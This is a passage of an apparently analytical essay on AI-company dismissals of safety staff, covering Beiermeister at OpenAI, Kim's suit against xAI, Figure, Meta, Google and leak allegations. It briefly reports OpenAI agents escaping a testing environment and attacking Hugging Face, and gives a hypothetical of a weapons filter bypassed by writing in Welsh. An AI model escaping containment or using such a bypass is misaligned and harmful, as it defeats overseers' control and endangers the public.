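In its quoted statement, OpenAI does not accuse her of anything either. Landymore writes that OpenAI "maintains" she discriminated, but Gizmodo more cautiously writes that she "was told" this was why she was losing her job. Someone then passed the accusation to a newspaper, and she had to deny it in public. The source could have been a manager who wanted to discredit her or a friend who found the accusation ridiculous.

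It is also unclear who accused her. TechSpot reports that a male colleague did, but other outlets say only that she was accused of discriminating against a male colleague, which a third person could have reported. If the man did complain himself, he was also an employee raising a concern, and OpenAI had to look into it and protect him from retaliation. Dismissals over alleged leaks seldom involve a colleague in that position, because the company is usually the only party claiming harm.

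### How this ground differs from a leak

An employee accused of a leak can argue about it in public. Aschenbrenner, for example, described his planning document in enough detail for readers to judge how serious the breach was. Computer logs also record who opened or sent a file.

Discrimination means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as sex, which might involve giving them a lower bonus, denying them a promotion or regularly leaving them out of meetings. Records may show that a man was not promoted, but investigators have to work out why from messages and interviews with him, his manager and their colleagues. A company has good reason to keep those interviews private, because witnesses would otherwise be reluctant to talk. Beiermeister could hardly defend herself in detail without identifying the man, who might then accuse her of punishing him for his complaint.

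The public does not know what kind of discrimination OpenAI meant. Several outlets used the phrase "sexual discrimination", which a hurried reader could mistake for sexual harassment, but no report accuses Beiermeister of harassment.

A company looking for an excuse to remove a critic might find an accusation of discrimination convenient. Few people would expect the company to publish the details, and the critic's allies might hesitate to defend someone who may have mistreated a colleague. But a false accusation of discrimination would be harder to arrange than a leak charge, because it needs at least one person willing to lie or exaggerate, whereas a security team can search a researcher's files until it finds a breach. The company could more easily respond to a real but minor complaint with an unusually severe punishment, which would also be much harder for an outsider to detect.

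An accusation of discrimination may also damage a career more than an accusation of leaking. People who care about AI safety may admire someone who showed a document to outside researchers, and two of OpenAI's rivals hired Izmailov after the leak allegation against him. A manager accused of discrimination has to explain it to any employer considering her for another management job.

### The mentorship programme

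The Journal reported that Beiermeister started a peer-mentorship programme for women at OpenAI in early 2025. People familiar with the programme said it connected women from different parts of the company, who met in small groups to discuss "career strategies".

Landymore tells readers to "read between the lines" and notes that the Trump administration, which is on good terms with OpenAI, was pressing companies to abandon diversity programmes. Landymore implies that OpenAI, or somebody there, treated a women's group as discrimination against men.

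This is a guess, and none of the Journal's sources is reported to have said it. The programme was about a year old when OpenAI fired her, and if the company thought it was unfair, it could have closed it or opened it to men. The accusation concerned one male colleague, which seems more like a dispute between two people, though he might have wanted to join. If the accusation was about the programme, OpenAI's stated ground would be narrowly accurate but still a poor reason to fire anyone, and adult mode would be a less likely explanation.

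### Whether her opposition contributed

OpenAI had a plausible motive. The chief executive had publicly promised a product, it was already late, and the vice president responsible for the rules on using it was telling colleagues that it was a bad idea. That month, OpenAI also went ahead with the work despite a unanimous warning from its own advisory council on well-being and AI, made up of eight researchers and experts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

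Some other employees also objected to the plan, according to Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026). There is no report that OpenAI dismissed any of them, which slightly supports the company's side of the dispute. But a vice president of product policy could probably have delayed the launch, whereas OpenAI could ignore a junior engineer's objection.

OpenAI dismissed her after a leave of absence, and nobody has reported how long it lasted or what it was for. She may have been ill or looking after a relative. OpenAI may instead have put her on leave while it investigated her, in which case the inquiry began before January.

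The date of the complaint would be the most useful thing to know. If the colleague complained before Beiermeister said anything about adult mode, nobody can have invented the complaint in response. OpenAI would have more to explain if he complained soon afterwards, or if a manager who supported the feature encouraged him to. It would also help to know how the company treated other managers it found to have discriminated. Employers often respond to a first case with a warning or training, so her dismissal may mean that OpenAI treated her more harshly than usual or that the conduct was serious.

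Without any of this, the case for retaliation is weaker than Aschenbrenner's, because it has only a motive and a loose order of events.

### What became of adult mode

In mid-January, to prepare for the launch, OpenAI began using an age-prediction system, which estimates from a person's behaviour whether they are under 18. The council had learned that month of the decision to go ahead and was "furious", according to Sherwood News. Its members expected users to become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and minors to gain access to it. One of them, thinking of people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

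The Journal reported in March that the age-prediction system had at one point mistaken minors for adults about 12 per cent of the time. According to The Decoder, ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate would have classed about 12 million of them as adults. The Next Web gives a figure of about 10 per cent, but describes it as the share of all users the system might misclassify.

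Engineers also had trouble filtering out scenes of incest and bestiality, which the models produced after being trained on data that included sexual material. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".

OpenAI postponed adult mode again in early March, saying it wanted to focus on other products. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. OpenAI said it would first do "long-term research" on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment. In September, the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

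Beiermeister's reported worry about teenagers was therefore well founded. A filter that misses one minor in eight is a poor way to keep teenagers away from pornography, and the council independently reached the same conclusion. OpenAI might have fixed this before a launch, since the 12 per cent figure describes the system at one stage of its development. But the problem has persisted even since August, when OpenAI introduced a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers that avoids romantic language. OpenAI enrols every under-18 it "can detect", according to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026), so a teenager whom the system takes for an adult still gets the ordinary version.

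Less evidence supports her other reported concern, about child-exploitation content. OpenAI's trouble with incest and bestiality shows that sexual training data produced material the company did not want and could not easily block, but the published accounts do not mention sexual content involving children. Emotional dependence, which dominated the council's objections and OpenAI's explanation for the delay, is not among the objections attributed to her.

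OpenAI's decision to drop adult mode in March is little evidence of why she lost her job in January. The company was still pressing ahead with the feature in January, so its later willingness to drop it doesn't show that it wouldn't have fired a vice president over it. The investors' doubts and the engineers' difficulties may also have influenced the decision more than anything she had said. Even if she was right about teenagers, that doesn't make it less likely that she treated a colleague unfairly.

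### Since February 2026

No lawsuit by Beiermeister is publicly known, and she appears to have made no further public statement about the firing. She could still be disputing it privately, because a complaint to a government agency can remain confidential and OpenAI's 2024 exit contract sent disputes to private arbitration. It is not known whether she signed a similar agreement.

She is now a partner at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, whose website says she led "AI safety work" at OpenAI. The firm is an investor in OpenAI, and Altman played in a party game it filmed for a web series (Dotan, 2026, *Founders Fund's New Media Play*). The partners could easily have asked people at OpenAI about her. They either did not believe the accusation, did not think it serious or did not care, so it has not kept her out of a senior job. The firm's investment in OpenAI gives her another reason not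 to reopen the dispute.

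## Dismissals taken to court: Devin Kim against xAI and similar suits

Neither Aschenbrenner nor Beiermeister is known to have sued OpenAI, so nobody has had to answer questions under oath about why they lost their jobs. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company in Santa Clara County, California, in June 2026, alleging that it had fired him in September 2025 because he kept warning that its chatbot Grok was unsafe. xAI has given no public reason for dismissing him.

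### What Kim alleges

Kim joined xAI in 2024 and had a leadership position within months, according to the Reuters report *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (Claims Journal, 2026). He led research tooling, the software xAI's researchers used to develop Grok. He therefore knew the training process well, though testing models for danger doesn't seem to have been his main job.

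Kim says he complained to his supervisors repeatedly. According to Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026), the risks he reported were discrimination, misinformation and the use of Grok to develop dangerous weapons. In the complaint, his lawyers write that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". They had good reason to mention unlawful acts, because the law protects an employee who reports lawbreaking more readily than one who thinks a product is dangerous.

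The most specific allegation concerns Grok Code 1, a model for programmers. Kim says that Jimmy Ba, his supervisor and a co-founder of xAI, tried to avoid safety testing that the European Union required, and would rather have released a riskier model than one that performed worse, according to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026). This should be easier to check than a general complaint about priorities, because a court can determine whether the law required the testing, and if Ba tried to avoid it, he probably discussed that with somebody in writing.

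Kim does not blame Elon Musk, who founded xAI. According to the suit, Musk expected the company to test its models properly, and Ba ignored him. This position is convenient for Kim because it lets Musk agree that Kim was right about safety. But an employer is normally responsible when one of its managers fires someone illegally, so xAI could lose even if Musk knew nothing about it.

Kim planned to present his safety findings to xAI's leadership in the week of 15 September 2025. He says Ba met him beforehand and fired him without a clear explanation. He is suing xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, for retaliation and wrongful discharge, and wants compensatory and punitive damages and a declaration that the companies broke the law.

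Kim sued three days before a planned share sale that SpaceX expected to raise about $75 billion, and a week after the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, announced him as its president. He had reasons to want publicity that week, and his lawyers may have hoped that SpaceX would pay to avoid it. These motives may help explain when he sued, but they are weak evidence about what happened in Ba's meeting nine months earlier.

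### The company's response

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to reporters' questions about the suit. By early December 2026 no ruling had been reported, and xAI's formal answer to the allegations had not surfaced either.

The closest the company came to an official response was testimony at a New York City Council hearing on 16 October. The company, by then called SpaceXAI, had missed an earlier hearing and attended this one under subpoena, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. Gabriela Castillo Madrid, its senior manager of global government affairs, testified under oath that she was unaware of Kim's dismissal and his allegations. Julie Menin, the Council's speaker, told reporters afterwards, "I believe she is lying even under oath" (Kang, 2026, *xAI Safety*).

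A government affairs manager might well know nothing about one engineer's dismissal a year earlier. It is harder to believe that she hadn't heard of the allegations, because Reuters and Bloomberg had reported them four months before and Kim was a witness at the same hearing. But Menin offered no evidence that the manager lied, and Menin was hardly neutral, having just introduced a bill to give people who report lawbreaking by AI companies a share of the fines. The testimony left xAI without a stated reason for firing Kim, and the company had chosen not to send someone who knew the reason.

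Kim told the Council that only three of the company's 200 technical employees worked on AI safety training while he was there. He also said that the company pressed him to bypass safety features, and that his boss told him ensuring AI safety was useless because AI would "kill us all anyway". Kang does not name the boss, though Kim's complaint identifies Ba as his supervisor.

The staffing figure may depend on what counts as safety training. It could leave out people who write filters or test finished models, so the number working on safety may have been larger. A staff list would settle most of this. The remark about everyone dying is less useful as evidence, because it may have been a considered opinion or a grim joke, and so far only Kim has reported it.

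### Grok's later image scandal

Kim's suit came months after a global uproar over people using Grok to digitally undress others, as Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) noted. Women whom Grok had depicted in sexual situations brought a proposed class action. In September 2026 a federal judge in California refused to pause it or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. In October, Menin was still able to get Grok to produce a sexualised image of herself within seconds during the hearing.

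The scandal supports Kim's general complaint that xAI released products without adequate safeguards. Serious testing would presumably have revealed that its image tools undressed people on request. But according to press accounts, the risks he reported were discrimination, misinformation and weapons, not fake sexual images. A model that produces such images can still refuse to explain how to make a bomb, and the reports of his suit don't mention anyone using Grok to build a weapon.

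An earlier episode relates more directly to Kim's warning about discrimination. In July 2025, while he still worked at xAI, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts. His managers knew about this before they dismissed him.

Neither episode shows why Ba dismissed Kim, since Ba could have ignored a correct warning and then fired him over a quarrel about deadlines. The image scandal happened after Kim had gone, so it cannot have influenced anyone's decision in September.

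### The missed presentation

Kim's best evidence for the cause of the firing is its date. If Ba had been defying Musk's instructions on safety, as the suit alleges, a presentation to the leadership might have exposed him. That would give Ba a more specific motive than general irritation with a critic. Calendar invitations would show whether the meeting was scheduled, who was invited and whether Ba knew about it. It would matter a lot whether Musk was invited.

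The same events could also have an innocent explanation. A manager who had already decided to dismiss somebody for another reason would naturally do it before that person addressed the company's leaders, because doing it a week later would look even worse. And since Kim says he complained repeatedly, a dismissal in almost any month would have followed one of his complaints. The most helpful evidence would be the date on which Ba first discussed removing him, and whether the presentation was already planned by then.

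Ba left xAI in February 2026. He had led both research and safety there, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026), so Kim's complaints about safety were partly complaints about Ba's own work. xAI's most important witness no longer depends on it for a job. But he has little reason to help Kim, because Kim accuses him personally and he left xAI on friendly terms, thanking Musk and promising to "stay close as a friend of the team".

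### Gruendel against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, head of product safety at Figure AI, which builds humanoid robots for general work, lost his job in the same month as Kim. He sued in federal court in Northern California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that he accuses the company of rejecting several of his safety proposals because it wanted to get a robot to market quickly.

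He had warned executives that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull". His lawyers say Figure fired him days after his "most direct and documented safety complaints", according to OODA Loop's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower*. Investors had a lot of money at stake in the product. *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025) reported that a September 2025 funding round valued Figure at $39 billion, 15 times its valuation in early 2024.

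Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his allegations in court. According to his complaint, the company told him at the time that the reason was a change in business direction. If that is right, his lawyers can ask whoever fired him why the reason changed. The change doesn't prove that either reason was a pretext, since employers sometimes give a softer reason in a dismissal meeting than they later give a reporter.

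Engineers can test his concern, unlike Kim's, by measuring how hard a robot's arm strikes and comparing the result with the force needed to break bone. Deciding whether Figure's precautions were adequate would take more judgement, since many factory machines could kill someone and people work near them safely behind barriers.

### Baig against Meta and Chatterjee against Google

Two better-known suits, though not about AI safety, are useful for comparison because both plaintiffs say a technology company fired them for telling their superiors something unwelcome. Attaullah Baig's case against Meta concerns data security, and Satrajit Chatterjee's case against Google concerns research integrity.

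Baig, who worked on security at WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, filed a federal suit in September 2025. He alleges that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data and could have taken it without leaving a trace. He says he warned his managers and eventually Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and that his superiors began to criticise his performance three days after his first report. Meta fired him in February 2025. The company says that his claims are distorted, that his work was poor, and that several senior engineers independently judged it below expectations. It also notes that the US Department of Labor dismissed an earlier complaint from him after finding no retaliation.

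Chatterjee was a researcher at Google. In 2021 *Nature* published a Google team's paper on using reinforcement learning to arrange the components of a computer chip. The team said its results matched or beat those of human engineers. Chatterjee and several colleagues wrote a paper challenging the claims. The New York Times reported in May 2022 that Google had declined to publish their paper and had fired him that March. Google said it had dismissed him "with cause", without naming the cause, and that his group's paper had not met its standards. Anna Goldie, one of the *Nature* paper's two lead researchers, told the Times that he had spent years spreading misinformation about her and her co-lead.

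In his suit, Chatterjee alleges that Google punished him for objecting to its using overstated results to win a cloud-computing customer. If that is true, he was reporting possible fraud as well as disagreeing about the science. The science remains disputed. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and found that older techniques often did better. The team that developed it replied that the researchers had not trained the system as the *Nature* paper described. *Nature* investigated and let the paper stand with an addendum.

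His case resembles Gebru's more than Kim's. In both, Google refused to release a critical paper, citing its quality, and then parted with a researcher who would not accept the decision.

### Poor performance as a stated ground

Figure and Meta both attribute the dismissals to poor performance. Poor performance, like discrimination, is harder for an outsider to check than a leak. It is a matter of judgement, and the people judging it are often the ones the employee has criticised.

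Lawyers usually begin with the employee's past performance reviews. If a manager praised an engineer for three years and called her incompetent a month after she complained, the company has to explain what changed. There may be a good explanation, such as a new boss with higher standards or a promotion to a job she could not do. Good reviews are also weaker evidence than they seem, because many managers avoid writing down criticism. Still, if a company says it had been worried about someone for a year, it ought to have at least one email from that year that mentions the concern.

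The order of events matters more than the number of days between them. Suppose a manager starts recording missed deadlines in January, the engineer complains about safety in March and the company fires her in April. The record began before she complained, so the short gap between complaint and dismissal is less suspicious than it looks. She may have complained because she expected to be fired and hoped that complaining would protect her. Baig describes the opposite sequence, with criticism beginning three days after his first report. If his earlier reviews were good, that timing is hard for Meta to explain. But Meta kept him for at least two more years, which suggests it was in no hurry to get rid of him.

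A written complaint helps establish this order because it proves what the employee said and who received it. A manager can more easily deny having understood a spoken remark than an email he answered. This is why Gruendel's lawyers stress that his last complaints were documented. Kim says he complained repeatedly, but no message from him to Ba has been published. If he made most of his warnings aloud, the slides for his cancelled presentation may be the best record of them.

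Comparing a fired employee with similar colleagues can also help show why they were fired. Meta cut about 5 per cent of its staff as low performers in the month it fired Baig, so its records should show how it treated other managers with ratings like his. A start-up such as Figure may never have employed another head of product safety, so there may be no one to compare with Gruendel.

An allegation of poor performance is particularly difficult for safety staff, because doing their job well can look like doing it badly. A head of product safety who asks for more tests delays the product. His manager may sincerely think him slow, negative and hard to work with, and may say so in a review without meaning to punish him. The stated ground would then be honest, yet he would have lost his job for raising concerns. Deciding such a case would require knowing what the bad reviews criticised. Late reports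 and rudeness to junior staff are ordinary failings, but if the reviews complain mainly that he kept objecting to launches, "poor performance" means that he raised concerns.

### What a lawsuit can bring out

A complaint filed in court contains one side's allegations, selected by lawyers, and reporters may quote it for months before anyone tests them. Discovery is more useful because each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Kim's lawyers could ask for Ba's messages from September 2025, the invitation to the presentation and any note that human resources made about the dismissal. xAI's lawyers could ask for Kim's messages, including any that show him quarrelling with colleagues or planning to leave.

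Ba would have to answer follow-up questions from a hostile lawyer who had read his emails. The Council hearing also produced sworn testimony, but the witness said she knew nothing about the dismissal. xAI would also have to commit to an explanation. It has so far avoided doing so, which protects it from contradiction but leaves Kim's account unopposed.

Even then, much of the evidence may stay private. Judges commonly let companies mark documents as confidential during discovery, and the public sees them only if a party files them in support of a motion or uses them at trial. A company can also ask the judge to seal material that reveals trade secrets, and there could be a lot of it in a case about how xAI trained Grok.

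The jury in Kim's case would decide whether xAI fired him illegally. It would not have to decide whether Grok could help someone make a biological weapon, and a verdict for xAI would not mean that its safeguards were good.

### Settlement and arbitration

A settlement usually ends the case before any of this happens. The company pays, the employee withdraws the suit, and both typically agree to keep the terms secret while the company admits nothing. The employee avoids years of legal costs and the risk of losing, and the company avoids having its executives questioned. The public is left with the original allegations and a denial. Even when the amount leaks, it doesn't reveal much, because a company with a strong defence may still pay to avoid the expense of a trial.

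Kim may be less willing than most to settle quietly, since he leads an organisation that wants the public to know about the risks of AI. That could make a settlement more expensive for xAI if it had to pay for his silence as well as his lost salary.

Arbitration can keep a dispute out of public view from the start. Many American employees agree to it when they are hired, and OpenAI's exit contract also required it. The hearings are closed and the decision is seldom published, so an employee can win compensation without outsiders learning what the evidence was. The arbitrator may also allow less discovery than a judge would.

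SpaceX has tried to send another dispute over firings to arbitration. Eight former employees say the company fired them for complaining about Musk's sexually charged social media posts. In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let them stay in court, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Says SpaceX Firing Fight Can Stay Out Of Arbitration*. The judges split 2–1, Holland (2026) reported in *Sexual harassment claims can trump SpaceX’s arbitration clauses*.

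The employees relied on a 2021 federal law that stops companies from forcing disputes over sexual assault or sexual harassment into arbitration. According to the American Association for Justice's *Holland-Thielen v. SpaceX* (2026), one issue on appeal was whether all their claims arose from the same conduct and the whole case could therefore stay in court. The association, which represents trial lawyers, was among the groups that filed a brief supporting the employees.

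That law lets an employee who complains about the chief executive's sexual jokes insist on a public court. It would not help someone fired for warning that a chatbot could help make a biological weapon, who may have to argue the case in private. Kim's claims, as the press describes them, involve no sexual harassment. It is not publicly known whether he signed an arbitration agreement at xAI, and there is no report that the company has asked the court to send his case to an arbitrator. If the case did go to arbitration, Ba could still have to explain the dismissal under oath, but probably not in public.

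## Leak allegations as a ground for firing

xAI has never said why it dismissed Kim. OpenAI and Google have at least named a ground, and against Aschenbrenner, Izmailov, Korbak, Balesni, Wang and Mitchell it was the mishandling of information.

Safety work makes such a breach easy to commit. Safety researchers see unreleased models, incident records and test results that show where safeguards fail. They also need to talk to people outside the company, who have much of the expertise and are supposed to check its work. Many other engineers handle equally valuable secrets, but someone who makes a chatbot run faster seldom needs to discuss that work with a non-profit. Before each conversation, safety researchers have to decide what to leave out. Anyone who does this every week will eventually breach a confidentiality agreement as broad as xAI's or OpenAI's, at least if it is read strictly.

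Companies can also easily allege a breach. If they search a safety researcher's files, they will probably find something that could count as one, and the accusation will sound plausible to everyone else. Leak allegations against safety staff might be common because these employees break the rules more often than their colleagues, because the rules give companies a convenient reason to fire them, or both.

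AI companies are also increasing their contact with outsiders. In September 2026 Anthropic said it would let evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices, and OpenAI had already let METR and Redwood Research in for six days after the attack on Hugging Face. Nolan noted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026) that OpenAI was separating sanctioned from unsanctioned sharing just as the industry was slowly inviting safety groups in.

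### Who received what

After OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang, Congressman Greg Casar wrote that the company seemed to be firing whistleblowers and promised to demand transparency. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a group that studies law and AI, declined to take a side because he did not know what information the three had shared or with whom. His caution was sensible, since the harm from a disclosure depends mainly on those two things. Nolan quotes both men.

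Suppose a test shows that a model's filter against questions about weapons fails whenever the user writes in Welsh. Telling a colleague or the board is part of a researcher's job, and telling an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement may be too. A regulator who learned of the fault could make the company fix it. If a journalist published the detail about Welsh before the company had fixed the fault, every reader would learn how to get past the filter. The journalist could avoid this by reporting only that a serious fault existed.

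The content may be a trade secret, a security detail that would help an intruder, a forecast of what the company will build and when, or evidence of danger. The Welsh test result is both a security detail and evidence of danger, so a company that calls it sensitive and a researcher who calls it a warning can both be honest.

| Recipient | Case | Content, as far as anyone knows |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Aschenbrenner's security memo | Security detail and evidence of danger |
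| Colleagues and managers | Gebru's message to the mailing list; Kim's cancelled presentation | A complaint about management; evidence of danger |
| Outside researchers | Aschenbrenner's planning document | A forecast |
| Evaluator | Korbak's contact with METR | Undisclosed |
| Unnamed "external parties" | Balesni's materials on monitorability | Disputed, possibly hints about model design |
| Regulator or legislature | Lemoine's talk with congressional staff | Alleged misconduct by Google |
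| Journalist | The Information's article on the Astra model | Model design; the source is unknown |
| General public | Lemoine's chats with LaMDA | Supposed evidence that a chatbot was sentient |
| Unidentified accounts | Mitchell's files | Business documents and colleagues' private data |
| Unknown | Izmailov's alleged leak | Unknown |

Wang does not belong in the table because nobody has publicly accused her of sharing the contents of the executive's email. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that the three had violated its policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information, and "accessing" fits her case.

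Nolan also cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information in OpenAI's investigation concerned the architecture of its infrastructure, which is separate from the architecture of the Astra model, the subject of The Information's article. If Bloomberg is right, OpenAI had a serious reason for concern, because knowing how a company's systems fit together is useful to an intruder. But METR was investigating how agents had escaped a testing environment, and it could hardly have done so without learning something about the systems they escaped.

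### The employer's argument

A thief who obtained a model's weights could run the model without its developer's safeguards, so a theft can itself be a safety disaster. A description of training methods could help a less careful developer build something similar. Aschenbrenner warned OpenAI's board about both kinds of loss. OpenAI could fairly reply that someone so worried about Chinese spies should have hesitated before sharing an internal document with three outsiders. He would presumably answer that his memo was about weights and algorithmic secrets, and that the document he shared contained neither.

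Companies also argue that confidentiality rules have to bind everyone. A Meta spokesperson told Quartz that leaking breaks the company's policies "no matter the intent". Security staff cannot tell from a log why someone shared information, and a spy in an AI laboratory could also claim to be helping a safety group. Courts protect a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to guard it, so a company that lets some employees share a secret may also find it harder to sue an employee who sells it.

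An employee who shares a document with good intentions may still misjudge whether a paragraph is safe to share, and the disclosure can't be undone. The document ends up on the outside researcher's laptop, which may be less secure than the company's systems, and even an honest researcher may forward it.

This argument is convincing for weights, training methods and unrepaired security holes. It is much less convincing for a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, which would not have helped anyone steal a model or build one. The argument also justifies enforcing the rules, but not necessarily by dismissal, since a warning enforces them too. Harsh penalties can discourage employees from reporting their own mistakes, which a company depends on them to do. Wang says she told the executive about the email within minutes. If OpenAI fired her over the email alone, the next person who opens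 the wrong message may not report it.

### The employees' argument

Employees reply that people never worked by the written rule. Taken literally, xAI's definition of confidential information would bar a researcher from telling a friend at another laboratory which problem he was working on. Managers know this and let people talk, so new staff learn what is allowed by watching their colleagues. Aschenbrenner says that sharing safety ideas with outsiders was normal at OpenAI in 2023. Korbak and colleagues write that Korbak upheld norms that had governed the company's dealings with third parties "since its early days".

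An unwritten norm can be hard to establish, though. People who discuss ideas freely in conversation may never send each other documents. The security department may be unaware of a safety team's habits, in which case it hasn't accepted them. A company is also entitled to change what it allows, provided it tells staff before punishing anyone, and OpenAI had good reason to become stricter after its agents had attacked another company. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues urge OpenAI to "set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations". This suggests they knew of no clear rules, though saying so also helps their case.

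A related complaint is that companies decide what was confidential only after it has been shared. By Aschenbrenner's account, OpenAI identified the line it considered confidential in his document when he and others pressed it to. If a careful employee could not have picked out that line in advance, the rule gave him no guidance. Governments mark classified papers, and a company could do the same or appoint someone to approve whatever goes out, so that authors do not have to guess. Aschenbrenner and Balesni both say they removed sensitive details first, which suggests they did not intend to leak, though it also means they knew the material needed checking.

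The most serious complaint is selective enforcement. If fifty people share documents with outsiders and the company fires only the one who criticised it, his breach does not explain why he lost his job. The complaint holds only if the company knew about the other forty-nine, since simply failing to catch them would not be unfair. Aschenbrenner therefore needs evidence that OpenAI's managers knew others were sharing documents and did nothing, not just his former colleagues' word that everyone did it.

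### Evidence that could settle it

OpenAI probably has most of this evidence already. Google Docs records who can open each file, so the company could count how many of its safety staff had shared internal documents with outside addresses in the autumn of 2023, and how many of them it disciplined. Aschenbrenner was right that such sharing was normal if dozens of them had done it, and wrong if he was almost the only one.

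The request that started the search of Leopold Aschenbrenner's files would be just as informative. Asking a security team to find out who gave information to a reporter is ordinary, but asking it to see what it could find on him would be close to proof of a pretext.

A document's sensitivity is easier to establish than either side's motives. An independent expert could read the document confidentially and report only whether it could have helped a competitor or an attacker. The people who received it could also give evidence, though they may be reluctant to disagree with a company whose cooperation they need for their work.

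### Firings with no known safety dispute

AI companies also fire people over confidential information when no safety concern seems to be involved. In February 2025, Meta dismissed about 20 employees at once for sharing confidential information outside the company (Roush, 2025, *Facebook parent fires 20 for leaking information*). The press had been reporting on its internal meetings and future products. According to Quartz, Mark Zuckerberg told employees in January, "Everything I say leaks." That month, Meta warned staff in a memo that it would fire leakers. It had also stopped letting employees vote on which questions Zuckerberg should answer at meetings.

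Meta did not name the 20 or say what they had leaked or to whom, so some may have had a grievance that nobody has reported. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, evidently thought leakers often wanted something changed. He told staff that people expect a leak to put pressure on the company, but that "the opposite is more likely".

In 2026 OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information to bet on prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of future events. Fidji Simo, who runs its applications, told staff that the person had used the information "in connection with external prediction markets", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company cited a policy against using such information for personal gain. It did not name the employee or describe the trades, but it told the public more about this breach than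 it has about Korbak's or Balesni's. This may be because the employee was anonymous. The press had already named the three researchers, so a precise accusation against them could have led to a defamation suit.

A prosecutor's accusations are usually more precise than an employer's. US authorities charged a Google security engineer with using inside information to make more than $1 million on Polymarket, a prediction market, by betting on what people were searching for, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026). His lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges in September 2026, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). The engineer knows which bets he has to explain, whereas Korbak says OpenAI never told him what he had said to METR that was wrong.

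These cases show that companies enforce their information rules, and not only against critics. They are weaker evidence of how a company treats a minor breach by someone it likes, because betting on an employer's secrets is much more clearly wrong than asking three researchers for comments on a document. The most useful comparison for an accused employee is with people who shared something, were quietly warned and kept their jobs. Those people never appear in the news, so public examples will always make enforcement look stricter and more even than it is.

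### Barret Zoph and Thinking Machines

Barret Zoph's firing from Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up he co-founded with Mira Murati after she left OpenAI, was bitterly disputed, but nobody mentioned safety. On 14 January 2026, Murati told staff that the company had dismissed him for "unethical conduct", according to *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026). The same day, Simo announced that OpenAI had hired him and two of his colleagues.

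Simo gave OpenAI's staff a different explanation in a memo. She wrote that Zoph had told Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving, and that Murati "fired him today". She mentioned reports that he was fired for unethical conduct and added, "We do not share these concerns." Unusually, OpenAI was now defending an employee against a vague accusation from his former employer.

*Inside OpenAI's Raid on Thinking Machines Lab* quotes a source who gave Murati's side. The source said that the start-up's leaders believed Zoph had committed serious misconduct the year before, which had broken Murati's trust, and that she fired him before she knew he was going to OpenAI. This is compatible with Simo's memo, because Zoph could have told Murati he might leave without saying where he was going. It is unclear why the company still employed him months after the misconduct if it was serious enough to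 justify dismissal, though the source said there had been further issues.

Simo also said publicly that the hiring had been under way for several weeks. If so, a co-founder had been negotiating with a much larger rival while he still had access to his own company's plans. Murati could have been justifiably angry about that. She also had a motive to announce a firing before the public learned of a defection, because investors dislike losing founders.

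If Zoph had published an essay about AI risk that Monday, many people would have concluded that Murati fired him for it. A vague charge made two days after an unwelcome announcement looks like retaliation, whether or not the announcement was about safety.

### Blake Lemoine's public disclosure

Most of these disputes are about whether anyone leaked anything, but Blake Lemoine published the material himself. Lemoine, a Google engineer, began testing the company's language model LaMDA for hateful or discriminatory speech in 2021. He came to believe that it was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences of its own. In April 2022 he sent a document arguing this to executives, who looked into the claim and rejected it.

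Google put Blake Lemoine on paid leave in June 2022 for breaking its confidentiality policy. The Washington Post reported that he had already invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and talked to a member of the House Judiciary Committee's staff about what he considered unethical conduct by Google. He then told the newspaper his story and posted an edited transcript of his conversations with LaMDA online. Google fired him in July, saying that it had discussed the matter with him for months and that he had persistently violated clear policies, including the duty to protect product information.

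Lemoine had published the transcript of a conversation with an unreleased Google product, so Google did not have to search his old files to find a breach. After June, he also knew that the company considered his disclosures a violation. He would presumably have kept his job if he had expressed his opinion only inside Google, where he had argued it for months before he went on leave.

The leave came before the transcript was published, so the publication cannot have been the reason for it. Telling congressional staff about suspected misconduct is very different from posting a company's data online, but Google did not distinguish between the two in its statement. The transcript mostly embarrassed Google. It probably did the company little commercial harm, since it consisted of a chatbot talking about its feelings.

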